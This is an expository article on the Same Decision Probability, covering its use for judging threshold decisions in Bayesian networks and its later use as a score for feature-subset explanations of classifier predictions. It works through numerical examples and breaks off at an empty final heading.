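# Same Decision Probability: measuring how well a subset of features explains a prediction

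## Predictions when some features are unknown

The Same Decision Probability (SDP) is the probability that a model's decision stays the same when some facts about a case are known and the rest are unknown. Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced it in 2010 to check decisions that people make from incomplete evidence. Later researchers used it in explainable AI, the study of why a trained model produced a particular output, to explain single predictions. They reasoned that if a few facts about a patient already make the decision nearly certain, those facts are a plausible reason for it.

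People want explanations for ordinary uses of machine learning. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives the examples of a refused loan, a rejected application to an academic program and a recommendation for surgery, and adds that courts may need an explanation to assign blame.

### Which facts would have been enough?

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses a patient's age, blood type and weight to predict whether the patient is susceptible to a disease. Susan is 55 or over, has blood type A and is overweight, and the model outputs yes. Her age and blood type are enough to guarantee this output, because the model outputs yes for every patient of 55 or over with blood type A, whatever their weight. Her age and weight are also enough. No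 single feature is enough, but age is the only one that can change the output by itself, since the model would output no if Susan were under 55.

Age, blood type and weight are the model's *features*, the quantities it takes as input. Susan's three values together form an *instance*, the input whose prediction we want to explain. A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into classes, here yes and no, while a *regressor* outputs a number, such as the price of a house.

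To check whether age and blood type are enough, we hold those two at Susan's values and let weight take any value it could have had. The features we hold in place are the *fixed features*, and the rest are the *free features*. Susan's weight is known, but the explanation sets it aside. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) similarly treats every feature outside an explanation as a missing value. Most models cannot run on an input with missing values, so we have to fill them in every possible way and look at the outputs.

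In Susan's case, all the outputs agree. With dozens of features, they seldom do unless most of the features are fixed. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, therefore object that explanations with an absolute guarantee often include too many features to be easily understood. The SDP is less strict because it allows some values of the unknown features to change the decision, provided those values are improbable enough.

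### Subsets and scores

Most users of explanation tools instead get a score for every feature. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) gives each feature one number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the model's average prediction and its output for the instance. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near the instance and reports the simple model's weights. In a diagnosis of flu, for example, a headache might count in favour and the absence of fatigue against.

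Scores show the direction and size of each feature's effect on a prediction, but not whether the two highest-scoring features would have been enough to produce the same decision without the others. Wang and colleagues also object that a separate number for each feature cannot easily express joint effects, as when two features cancel each other out. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list further weaknesses of scores like SHAP's, including sensitivity to correlations between features and a strong dependence on how the analyst defines the worth of a group of features. Other methods share the last weakness, since any method that treats features as unknown, including the SDP, needs an assumption about the values they might have taken.

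Subsets also tend to be shorter than lists of feature scores. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares SHAP with a logic-based tool on network-attack data. On one task, SHAP gave positive scores to 20–25 of 92 features, while a single minimal subset that guaranteed the prediction had 6–15 on average. On a task with 478 features, the figures were 59–90 for SHAP and 27–41 for the subset. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP because a reader can stop after the five largest scores, although SHAP scores, unlike subsets, come with no rule about where to stop.

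More than one subset of features can be enough to explain the same prediction. Shih and colleagues describe a university admissions classifier with four yes/no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having a good grade average. They list its output for all 16 possible applicants. An applicant with all four features is admitted, but experience and grades would have been enough, since all four possible applicants with both are admitted. First application, exam and grades would also have been enough, as would experience, first application and exam. The exam is unnecessary in the first of these explanations but necessary in the other two, so a rejected applicant who saw only one of them could misjudge how much the exam matters.

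### From a probability to a decision

The *conditional probability* P(Y | Z) is the probability of Y among the cases where Z holds, or P(Y and Z) divided by P(Z). Many classifiers compute the conditional probability of the yes class given an instance's feature values. A separate step then makes the decision, which is yes if the probability is at or above a *decision threshold* T and no otherwise. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the guide to the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of estimating the chance of rain tomorrow and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. The right T depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Shih and colleagues suggest 90% for a classifier that infers pregnancy from three tests.

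The decision does not show how far the probability is from the threshold. With T = 0.5, inputs with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same decision.

It often helps to replace a probability p with its *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because evidence that multiplies the odds adds to the log-odds. In base 2, even odds have log-odds 0, odds of two to one have log-odds 1, and odds of eight to one have log-odds 3. A negative value means that "no" is the more likely class. The threshold converts the same way, so T = 0.5 becomes a log-odds threshold of 0.

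### Bayesian networks and naive Bayes

The SDP grew up around *Bayesian networks*, which are compact descriptions of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. A network has a node for each variable and arrows between nodes that never form a loop. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and each node carries a table of conditional probabilities given its parents' values. To get the probability of a complete set of values, one multiplies together the matching entry from every table, by the formula in the textbook section *Belief Networks*:

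$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \text{parents}(X_i)).$$

A Bayesian network becomes a classifier when one of its variables is the class and others are the features. In the simplest version, the *naive Bayes classifier*, the only arrows run from the class to each feature. This assumes that, within a class, the value of one feature carries no information about the value of another. Real data rarely satisfy this assumption, but it greatly reduces how many numbers the model needs. For yes/no features, it needs only the overall probability of the class and two probabilities per feature.

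### A classifier with three features

*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) gives a naive Bayes network small enough to work through by hand. The yes class starts with probability 0.3, and there are four features, each positive or negative. One feature has been observed to be positive. That feature is positive with probability 0.7 in the yes class and 0.3 in the no class, so the probability of "yes class and positive" is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the probability of "no class and positive" is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. These are equal, so the yes class now has probability 0.5. This probability already accounts for the observed feature, so the rest of the calculation needs only the other three.

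Call the other three features A, B and C, and set T = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the yes class after seeing values a, b and c are

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid a,b,c)}{P(\text{no}\mid a,b,c)}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid \text{yes})}{P(a\mid \text{no})}\cdot\frac{P(b\mid \text{yes})}{P(b\mid \text{no})}\cdot\frac{P(c\mid \text{yes})}{P(c\mid \text{no})}.$$

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the product into a sum. The first factor contributes 0, and each of the others contributes what Chen and colleagues call a *weight of evidence*. A positive A is eight times as probable in the yes class as in the no class (0.8 against 0.1), so its weight is log₂ 8 = 3. A negative A has probability 0.2 in the yes class and 0.9 in the no class, so its weight is log₂(0.2/0.9) ≈ −2.17. The same calculation gives the weights of B and C.

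| Feature | P(positive) in the yes class | P(positive) in the no class | Weight if positive | Weight if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | +3.00 | −2.17 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | +1.22 | −1.22 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | +1.22 | −1.22 |

The decision is yes when the three weights add up to 0 or more. If A is positive, its weight is 3.00, and B and C can subtract at most 1.22 each. The sum is then at least 3.00 − 2.44 = 0.56, so the decision is yes whatever B and C are. If A is negative, its weight is −2.17. The sum is then 0.27 if B and C are both positive, −2.17 if only one is, and −4.61 if neither is. So the decision is yes exactly when A is positive or both B and C are.

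These weights are scores, one for each feature, and for a naive Bayes classifier they describe the log-odds completely. For an instance with all three features positive, the weights of A, B and C are 3.00, 1.22 and 1.22. These numbers alone do not show that A is enough by itself. Showing that also requires the weights B and C would have if they were negative.

The network also gives the probability of each input. The features are independent within a class, so the probability of an input given a class is the product of its feature probabilities. Each class has probability 0.5, so the input's overall probability is the average of the two products. For three positives, this is 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.2005. The results for the eight possible inputs are as follows.

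| A | B | C | Probability of the input | Log-odds of yes | Probability of the yes class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 0.2005 | 5.44 | 0.978 | yes |
| + | + | − | 0.0945 | 3.00 | 0.889 | yes |
| + | − | + | 0.0945 | 3.00 | 0.889 | yes |
| + | − | − | 0.0605 | 0.56 | 0.595 | yes |
| − | + | + | 0.0895 | 0.27 | 0.547 | yes |
| − | + | − | 0.1155 | −2.17 | 0.182 | no |
| − | − | + | 0.1155 | −2.17 | 0.182 | no |
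| − | − | − | 0.2295 | −4.61 | 0.039 | no |

The fourth column gives the probability of each input, and its entries add to 1. The sixth gives the probability of the yes class given that input, and it alone determines the decision.

The features are independent within each class but not overall. A is positive with probability 0.45, the sum of the first four rows, and A and B are both positive with probability 0.2005 + 0.0945 = 0.295. When A is positive, B is therefore positive with probability 0.295/0.45, or about 0.66, compared with 0.5 overall. This is because a positive A makes the yes class more likely, which in turn makes a positive B more likely.

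For the instance in the top row, A alone is enough to fix the decision, and so are B and C together. B alone is not enough, because the decision becomes no if A and C are both negative. That input has probability 0.1155, which makes it more common than four of the five inputs that get a yes.

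## The original measure: would more observations change the decision?

Darwiche and Choi designed the SDP for free features that, unlike Susan's weight, have not been observed yet. A decision maker uses a Bayesian network to compute a probability from a few readings. The probability is above the threshold, but other relevant facts are still unobserved. Acting now saves the trouble of finding them out, but they might have reversed the decision.

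Threshold decisions are common in medical diagnosis, fault diagnosis, intrusion detection and educational testing, partly because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they don't require assigning a value to each outcome. But a probability above T can fall below it after the next observation. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) therefore lists the SDP, alongside sensitivity analysis, among the methods that help users judge whether they are ready to decide. Sensitivity analysis varies the probabilities in the network, while the SDP keeps those probabilities fixed and considers the possible values of unobserved variables.

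### Two unreliable sensors

Darwiche and Choi were originally concerned with decisions based on noisy sensors. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which a hypothesis D is equally likely to be positive or negative. Sensor 1 measures a quantity that has the same sign as D 90% of the time. Sensor 2 measures a second quantity that matches the first 90% of the time, so its evidence about D is less direct. Each sensor is truthful with probability 0.81, stuck on positive with probability 0.09, stuck on negative with probability 0.09, and "lying" (showing the opposite of the true value) with probability 0.01.

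When both sensors read positive, the network gives a probability of 0.881 that D is positive. This is above the threshold T = 0.6, so the decision is yes.

We want to know whether the decision would stay the same if we learned the condition of the sensors. Of the 16 combinations of conditions, only nine are consistent with the readings, because a sensor stuck on negative could not have read positive.

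| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Probability of this combination | Probability that D is positive | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truthful | truthful | 0.7811 | 0.90 | yes |
| stuck on positive | truthful | 0.0964 | 0.82 | yes |
| truthful | stuck on positive | 0.0964 | 0.90 | yes |
| truthful | lying | 0.0011 | 0.90 | yes |
| stuck on positive | stuck on positive | 0.0214 | 0.50 | no |
| stuck on positive | lying | 0.0012 | 0.18 | no |
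| lying | stuck on positive | 0.0012 | 0.10 | no |
| lying | truthful | 0.0011 | 0.10 | no |
| lying | lying | 0.0001 | 0.10 | no |

If sensor 1 is truthful, D is positive with probability 0.90, regardless of sensor 2. If sensor 1 is stuck, its reading is uninformative, but the probability is still 0.82 if sensor 2 is truthful. If both are stuck, neither reading is informative and the probability returns to 0.50.

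Four of the nine combinations keep the decision at yes. Their probabilities add up to 0.975, which is the SDP. Most of the remaining 0.025 comes from the case where both sensors are stuck.

### The definition

Arthur Choi, Yexiang Xue and Darwiche gave the formal definition in 2012. Let **e** be the observations in hand, d the hypothesis, and **H** a set of unobserved variables. For a decision that P(d | **e**) ≥ T supports,

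$$\mathrm{SDP}(d,\mathbf{H},\mathbf{e},T)=\sum_{\mathbf{h}}\,[\,P(d\mid \mathbf{e},\mathbf{h})\ge T\,]\;P(\mathbf{h}\mid \mathbf{e}).$$

The sum runs over all complete assignments **h** of values to the unobserved variables, which are the rows of the table in the example. The square bracket equals 1 if the hypothesis would still reach the threshold once **h** is known, and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the probability of **h** given the observations.

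The weights depend on the evidence. Before any reading, sensor 1 is stuck on positive with probability 0.09. After two positive readings, this probability rises to 0.119, because a sensor stuck on positive was certain to read positive.

The set **H** of further observations is also a choice. In the example, it contains the conditions of the two sensors but not the quantities they measure, so those quantities stay unknown in every row and the network averages over them. The SDP depends on this choice, because a decision that is unlikely to change after observing one set may be more likely to change after observing a larger one.

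The 2012 formula covers only decisions that the hypothesis wins by reaching the threshold. Chen and colleagues generalise it to any rule F that turns a probability distribution over D into a decision:

$$\mathrm{SDP}(F,D,\mathbf{H},\mathbf{e})=\sum_{\mathbf{h}}\,[\,F(P(D\mid \mathbf{e},\mathbf{h}))=F(P(D\mid \mathbf{e}))\,]\;P(\mathbf{h}\mid \mathbf{e}).$$

The rule can apply a threshold, select the most probable of several classes, or select the option with the highest expected utility. The general form also covers a "no" decision, which stays the same when the probability remains below T.

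Before any features are observed, the classifier with features A, B and C decides yes, because the starting probability just meets the threshold. The decision stays yes for five of the possible inputs, which have a total probability of 0.5395. The chance that observing all three features would leave the decision unchanged is therefore only slightly better than even.

### Posterior, margin and SDP

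The probability of the hypothesis given the observations, P(d | **e**), is its *posterior* probability. The posterior and the SDP come from the same table. The posterior of 0.881 is the average of the fourth column, weighted by the third. The SDP of 0.975 is the sum of the third column over the rows where the fourth column is at least 0.6.

If the unobserved variables would reveal D completely, the SDP of a yes decision equals the current probability of the hypothesis. Every entry in the fourth column would then be 0 or 1, and the decision would stay the same exactly when the hypothesis is true. If the unobserved variables have no bearing on D, the SDP is 1 however uncertain D remains.

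Chen and colleagues use a network for detecting computer intrusions to show how much the SDP can differ between decisions that look alike. An intrusion has a prior probability of 0.5, and four sensors respond to it. Sensors 1 and 2 are weak, each reading positive with probability 0.55 during an intrusion and 0.45 otherwise. These probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40 for sensor 3, and 0.65 and 0.35 for sensor 4. The system raises an alarm when the probability of an intrusion is at least 0.55.

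Suppose the two weak sensors read positive. The probability is 0.60, enough for an alarm, but the SDP is only 52.97%, which is the chance that sensor 4 will also read positive. If it does, the alarm stands whatever sensor 3 shows. If it reads negative, the probability drops to at most 0.547, just short of the threshold.

Suppose instead that sensors 3 and 4 read positive. The probability is then 0.74, and the SDP is 100% because negative readings from both weak sensors would lower the probability only to 0.65. An SDP of 100% means that the other sensors cannot change the decision, but the decision can still be wrong. Under the network's probabilities, about one in four such alarms is false.

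In this pair, the steadier decision also has the larger margin over the threshold. A second pair of examples, with different sensor probabilities and T = 0.5, shows that the margin can't replace the Same Decision Probability. In both of these examples, sensors 3 and 4 read positive.

| | Posterior | Posterior if sensors 1 and 2 both read negative | SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative sensors 1 and 2 | 0.775 | 0.496 | 0.781 |
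| Less informative sensors 1 and 2 | 0.599 | 0.509 | 1.0 |

Further readings might overturn only the decision with the much larger margin. The middle column, which follows from the probabilities that Chen and colleagues list, also shows a weakness of the SDP. The two worst cases, 0.496 and 0.509, differ by little more than one percentage point, but the SDP counts the first as a complete change of decision and the second as no change because they are on opposite sides of 0.5.

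The margin is not worthless, since it sets a floor under the SDP. Let p be the posterior. It is an average over the possible values of the unobserved variables, in which the cases that keep the decision contribute at most 1 each and the others less than T. Hence p ≤ SDP + T(1 − SDP), and so

$$\mathrm{SDP}\ge\frac{p-T}{1-T}.$$

For the two cases in the table, the floors are 0.55 and 0.20. The actual values are far higher, so a small margin by itself is poor evidence that a decision is fragile.

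### Moving the threshold

People often choose the threshold T by judgment, so it matters whether a slightly different T would give a very different SDP. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, established properties of the measure for studying this and also applied them to explaining Bayesian network classifiers. The two-sensor example is small enough to work out the effect of every possible threshold.

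| Threshold T | Decision | SDP |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.10 | yes | 1.000 |
| above 0.10, up to 0.18 | yes | 0.998 |
| above 0.18, up to 0.50 | yes | 0.996 |
| above 0.50, up to 0.82 | yes | 0.975 |
| above 0.82, up to 0.881 | yes | 0.879 |
| above 0.881, up to 0.90 | no | 0.121 |
| above 0.90 | no | 1.000 |

The SDP moves in steps because it can change only when the threshold T passes the posterior or the probability in one of the nine rows. While the decision is yes, raising T can only remove rows from the sum, so the SDP falls or stays level. When T passes the posterior, the decision switches to no. The rows that matched the old decision don't match the new one, so the SDP drops from 0.879 to 0.121. Raising T further can only increase the SDP or leave it level.

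An analyst choosing between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 need not worry about the SDP here. But thresholds of 0.87 and 0.89 lead to opposite decisions with very different SDPs. At T = 0.89, the correct decision on the present evidence is no, even though there is an 88% chance that knowing the condition of the sensors would change it to yes. This is possible because that knowledge would usually raise the probability slightly, from 0.881 to 0.90, but would occasionally lower it a lot.

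### What to observe next

If the SDP is too low, the decision maker has to choose what to observe next. The standard approach is to compute the *value of information*, which is how much an observation would improve some measure of reward on average. A common reward is certainty about D, measured by the reduction in entropy. Chen and colleagues use the SDP as the reward instead.

Let **G** be the part of **H** that we might observe. For each possible result **g**, we make the decision that **g** supports and compute its SDP with respect to the variables still unobserved. The average over the results is the *expected SDP*:

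$$E(\mathbf{G})=\sum_{\mathbf{g}}P(\mathbf{g}\mid\mathbf{e})\;\mathrm{SDP}(\mathbf{H}\setminus\mathbf{G}\ \text{given}\ \mathbf{g},\mathbf{e}).$$

The *SDP gain* of **G** is its expected SDP minus the present SDP. In the three-feature classifier, the present SDP is 0.54. On average, observing A would raise it to 0.91, and observing B or C would raise it to 0.73, so A is the best feature to observe first.

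The most informative feature also gives the steadiest decision in that example, but this isn't always so. In another example from Chen and colleagues, D is positive with probability 0.5, and the decision is yes when the probability that D is positive, given the observations, is at least 0.80. Sensor S1 reads positive or negative and matches D 80% of the time. Sensor S2 matches D 75% of the time, reads neutral 20% of the time and gives the wrong sign 5% of the time. With nothing observed, the decision is no and its SDP is 0.595.

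By the usual measures, S2 is the better sensor. It provides 0.53 bits of information about D, compared with 0.278 for S1, and it leaves a larger average gap between the probabilities of the two states of D (0.7 compared with 0.6). But S1 has the higher expected SDP, 0.905 compared with 0.805 for S2. These averages come from the following results.

| Observation | Its probability | Probability that D is positive | Decision | SDP afterwards |
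|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 positive | 0.5 | 0.80 | yes | 0.81 |
| S1 negative | 0.5 | 0.20 | no | 1.00 |
| S2 positive | 0.4 | 0.94 | yes | 0.76 |
| S2 neutral | 0.2 | 0.50 | no | 0.50 |
| S2 negative | 0.4 | 0.06 | no | 1.00 |

Much of the information from S2 pushes the probability far past the threshold, where extra certainty doesn't change the decision. When S2's reading is neutral, the decision depends entirely on S1.

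The ranking in this example is sensitive to the threshold. A positive S1 brings the probability to exactly 0.80, which counts as yes only because the rule includes equality. With T = 0.81 and everything else the same, neither reading of S1 would change the decision, so its expected SDP would be no better than that of deciding at once (0.695). The expected SDP for S2 would be 0.905, and the ranking would reverse. Since the SDP depends on which side of the threshold each case falls on, it makes sense to repeat the calculation at a few nearby thresholds before acting on the ranking.

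Another limitation of choosing one observation at a time, under any measure of reward, is that it can miss features that are informative only together. Suppose D is positive exactly when one of two independent features is positive and the other negative, and each feature is equally likely to be positive or negative. Observing either feature alone doesn't change the probability of D, but observing both determines D. Only a search over sets of observations would find the pair.

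### Choosing features in advance

Sometimes features must be chosen before seeing any particular case, as when a clinic decides which tests to offer or an examiner decides which questions to set. In *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks*, Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2017) give each feature a cost and look for the set within a budget that has the highest expected SDP. Before any evidence is observed, expected SDP is the probability that a classifier with only those features makes the same decision as a classifier with all of them. Earlier exact methods worked only for naive Bayes classifiers, while theirs handles Bayesian networks in general.

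They illustrate the idea with the program chair of a conference, who wants each accepted paper to have at least a 60% chance of being high quality. Two reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair summarises their assessments. A program chair who read all three reports would accept exactly the papers with two positive reviews, but there is time to read only one report per paper. Reviewer 2's report is the most informative about quality, and the area chair's is the least. Yet following the area chair gives the same decision as reading everything for 92% of papers, compared with 90% for following reviewer 2.

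That advantage is smaller than it may seem. Only 10% of papers get two positive reviews, so a program chair who rejected every paper unread would also match the ideal decision 90% of the time. Agreement with the ideal decision is not the same as accuracy either. The network's probabilities imply that reviewer 2's verdict matches the true quality of 84.0% of papers and the area chair's of 83.5%. (A program chair who minds a bad acceptance more than a missed good paper, as a threshold of 60% implies, would still narrowly prefer the area chair.)

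The best set of features depends on the threshold because expected SDP does. On the standard test network *alarm*, Choi and colleagues found that a set of three features was best for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. From 0.7 upwards, one feature was enough for an expected SDP of 1.0. Information gain would select the same features at every threshold because its calculation does not involve the decision.

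Other researchers have applied the SDP to mammography reports and to adaptive tests, in which a student's answers determine the next question. Chen's doctoral thesis, *Robust Decision Making with the Same-Decision Probability*, uses the SDP to decide whether a tutoring system should ask more questions and whether a machine learning project has enough data.

Removing features can also make the old threshold unsuitable. Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give the example of a three-question quiz on a subject that only 10% of students have mastered. The instructor passes any student whose probability of mastery is at least 0.07, and 32% of students pass. If the instructor keeps only the hardest question, even a wrong answer leaves the probability above 0.07, so every student passes. If the instructor also raises the threshold to 0.15, only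 students who answer correctly pass, and the short quiz gives the same result as the full one for 75% of students.

That 75% is the *expected classification agreement* of the two classifiers. If the original classifier C uses features **F** and threshold T, and the trimmed classifier C′ uses a subset **F**′ and threshold T′, then

$$\mathrm{ECA}(C,C')=\sum_{\mathbf{f}}\,[\,C(\mathbf{f})=C'(\mathbf{f}')\,]\;P(\mathbf{f}),$$

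where **f**′ is the part of **f** that the trimmed classifier sees. When T′ = T, this is the expected SDP. Choi and Van den Broeck search for the subset and the new threshold together. Dropping only the easy question and moving the threshold to 0.10 gives an agreement of 91%. Dropping the most telling question instead, with a threshold of 0.30, gives 68%, which is no better than failing everybody, since 68% of students fail the full quiz.

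Choi and Van den Broeck argue for preserving the old classifier's behaviour rather than maximising accuracy, because Bayesian networks often contain expert knowledge that scarce data could not replace, especially in medicine, and because two equally accurate classifiers can make very different mistakes. They cite a pair with similar accuracy but markedly different gender bias. Their argument assumes that the original is worth imitating, since correcting its errors does not improve a trimmed classifier's score.

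### What a change of decision is worth

The SDP measures how likely a decision is to stay the same after more observations, without accounting for what a change would be worth. Even when the SDP is 99%, the remaining 1% could include a very large loss or gain.

The threshold T already accounts for some of the stakes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes the standard medical model, in which T is the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. A clinician whose threshold is 0.2 regards a missed disease as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. When a test is available, the model has two further thresholds, and the clinician orders the test if the probability lies between them. But T reflects the stakes of acting on a given probability. Once T is set, the SDP weights possible reversals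 only by their probability, regardless of how much each one matters.

Chen and colleagues offer an example in support of the SDP that is also a clear test of the objection. A venture capital firm can invest $5 million in a startup or leave the money in the bank, which yields $500,000. The startup's success depends on the quality of the founders' idea and on whether competitors succeed, and the firm can pay to find out about both. The example has two versions, one with an ordinary startup and one with a long shot. In both versions, the firm should leave its money in the bank given what it knows now, but learning both facts before choosing would raise its expected profit to $1.18 million. The information is therefore worth $680,000 in either version, and an analyst who looked only at that figure would treat the two problems alike.

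The SDP is 60% for the ordinary startup and 99% for the long shot. The firm would invest in the ordinary startup whenever the idea is good, which has a probability of 0.4. It would invest in the long shot only if the idea is good and the competitors fail, which has a probability of 0.01 but would bring a huge payoff. Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious firm might not want to pay for information that will almost certainly not change its decision.

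The two measures have an exact relationship here. Information has value only when it changes the decision, so

$$\text{value of information}=(1-\mathrm{SDP})\times\text{average gain when the decision changes}.$$

The expected gain is $680,000 for both the ordinary startup (0.4 × $1.7 million) and the long shot (0.01 × $68 million). The SDP shows whether that gain comes from a frequent modest improvement or a very rare large one, which can matter to a firm that can afford to investigate only a few startups.

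However, the SDP does not determine whether the firm should pay for more information. If the information on the long shot costs $100,000, a firm that stops because the SDP is 99% gives up an expected $580,000. Risk aversion may justify stopping, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their example leaves risk out of the utilities. If the firm included risk, the value of information would account for it, and the firm could use that value to decide without the SDP. The SDP is most useful on its own when nobody can assign credible values to the outcomes, which is also when people tend to decide by threshold. An SDP of exactly 100% is enough to decide even when the stakes are known, because the observations could not change the decision and so have no value for it.

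## From a test of robustness to a score for explanations

When someone asks for an explanation, the model has already received every feature of the instance and made its decision, so no evidence remains to be observed. We can still use the SDP by treating some of the known values as unknown, as with Susan's weight.

Wang and colleagues adapted the definition to this use. Let x be the instance, S the set of fixed features and x_S their values in the instance. Write κ for the classifier, so that κ(x) is its decision on x, and let m stand for one way of filling in the free features. Then

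$$\mathrm{SDP}_x(S)=\sum_{m}\,[\,\kappa(x_S,m)=\kappa(x)\,]\;P(m\mid x_S).$$

The sum is the total probability of the *completions* (ways of filling in the free features) that get the same decision as the instance.

We will use two example instances, both of which get a yes from the three-feature classifier. The *all-positive* instance has A, B and C positive, while the *mixed* instance has A negative and B and C positive. To score B alone for either instance, we keep the four inputs in which B is positive. Their total probability is 0.5, and the three that get a yes have a total probability of 0.3845. The SDP of B is therefore 0.3845/0.5, or 0.769.

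### A separate classifier

In the original definition, one Bayesian network supplied both the probabilities of the unobserved values and the decision about the hypothesis D. Wang and colleagues let any classifier make the decision, so the distribution only has to cover the features. In their experiments, the classifiers were forests of decision trees, and the distribution came from a probabilistic circuit, a kind of model that makes such probabilities quick to compute.

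Suppose we keep the probabilities of the eight inputs but replace the naive Bayes classifier with a majority vote, which outputs yes when at least two features are positive. For the all-positive instance, the SDP of A drops from 1 to 0.866, because the majority vote outputs no when only A is positive. The SDP of B stays at 0.769, because the two classifiers agree on every input in which B is positive.

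This change removes D from the formula. The original SDP described how well a belief about D would hold up, whereas the new one describes only the classifier's outputs, whether or not they are correct, so a few features can explain a classifier's decisions very well even if those decisions are usually wrong.

### Which decision has to stay the same

The second change is to the decision that the completions have to match. The original measure used the decision on partial evidence, which a Bayesian network can always make but most other classifiers cannot. Wang and colleagues instead use the decision on the full instance, which every classifier can make and which is the decision that needs explaining.

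The change makes no difference for the all-positive instance, because the network predicts yes from any part of that evidence. For the mixed instance, however, it does. If we know only that A is negative, the yes class has probability 0.182 and the network predicts no. The original SDP is the probability that this prediction would stay the same after we observed B and C, which is 0.837. But the network predicts yes for the full instance, so the explanatory SDP of A is the probability that observing B and C would lead to a yes, which is only 0.163.

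Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who has seen only A and is thinking of stopping there needs the 0.837. As a score for explanations, it would be badly misleading, because it would rank the negative A above the positive B as a reason for the yes, even though a negative A is evidence against it. With two classes, the measures are equal when the decision on the partial evidence matches the decision on the instance, and otherwise they add up to 1.

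| Fixed features | SDP, all-positive instance | SDP, mixed instance | Original measure, mixed instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| A | 1 | 0.163 | 0.837 |
| B | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| C | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.437 | 0.563 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.437 | 0.563 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### From scores to explanations

The full set of features always scores 1 because it leaves no feature free to vary, so the SDP alone would never favour a shorter explanation over the whole instance. The usual remedy is to choose a *target probability* δ and accept any subset whose SDP is at least δ. Such a subset is a *sufficient subset*. It is a *minimal subset* if none of its proper subsets is also sufficient, and a *smallest subset* if no sufficient subset has fewer features. Every smallest subset is minimal, but the converse need not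 hold.

In the top row of the table, no features are fixed and the SDP is 0.540, which is how often the classifier outputs yes. The 0.769 for B should be compared with this baseline. If a classifier approved 95% of all applicants, the empty subset would meet a target of 0.95 for every approved applicant, and the explanation of each approval would contain no features. Subsets that reach the target δ are therefore informative only if δ is well above the frequency of the decision.

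Several subsets can meet the same target. For the all-positive instance and δ = 1, A alone is a minimal subset, and so is the pair B and C. A is the smaller of the two, but at δ = 0.75 each of the three features is sufficient alone, so they tie on size. Wang and colleagues, who rank subsets by a related score, break ties by choosing the subset whose values are most common in the data. That rule would also prefer A to the pair at δ = 1, since A is positive in 45% of inputs while B and C are positive together in 29%. The convention is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how the classifier used those values.

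The scores also depend on the decision threshold T. Renooij used the SDP's response to changes in T to explain Bayesian network classifiers three years before Wang and colleagues published their definition. In the three-feature classifier, the least favourable input with A positive has a probability of 0.595 for the yes class, so A alone guarantees a yes for any threshold up to 0.595. At T = 0.6, that input gets a no and the SDP of A falls to 0.866, even though the all-positive instance has a probability of 0.978, far above the threshold.

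### Why an extra feature can lower the score

In the mixed instance, B alone scores 0.769. Adding A lowers the score to 0.437, and then adding C raises it to 1. So the SDP is not *monotone*, meaning a larger subset can score lower than a smaller one it contains.

The reason is that the score of B is an average over what A might be. Among inputs with B positive, A is positive with probability 0.59, and then the decision is certain to be yes. A is negative with probability 0.41, and then the probability of a yes is 0.437. The average is 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.437 = 0.769. Since a positive A would raise the probability of a yes above this average, a negative A has to lower it. The same holds for any free feature that affects the decision. If one of its values raises the probability, another lowers it, and the instance may contain the unfavourable one. (The exception is when the unfavourable value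 rules the decision out completely, because then no instance with that decision can contain it.)

Adding features to a sufficient subset can therefore make it insufficient, which complicates the search for small subsets. For example, with δ = 0.75, B alone is sufficient for the mixed instance, but A and B together are not.

The drops disappear when we average over instances. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that the SDP of a set of features, averaged over inputs drawn from the distribution, never falls when the set grows. In the three-feature classifier, this average is 0.503 with nothing fixed, 0.608 with B fixed, 0.899 with A and B fixed, and 1 with all three fixed. Knowing A helps on average, but in the mixed instance the value of A makes the classifier's decision less likely.

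Whether the drop is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants the reasons in favour of the yes can do without A. But 0.59 of B's score of 0.769 comes from inputs in which A is positive, unlike in the mixed instance. An explanation can thus reach its target by leaving out a fact that counts against the decision, if a more favourable value is likely under the distribution. The reader could not tell from the explanation that this had happened.

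### Logical sufficient reasons

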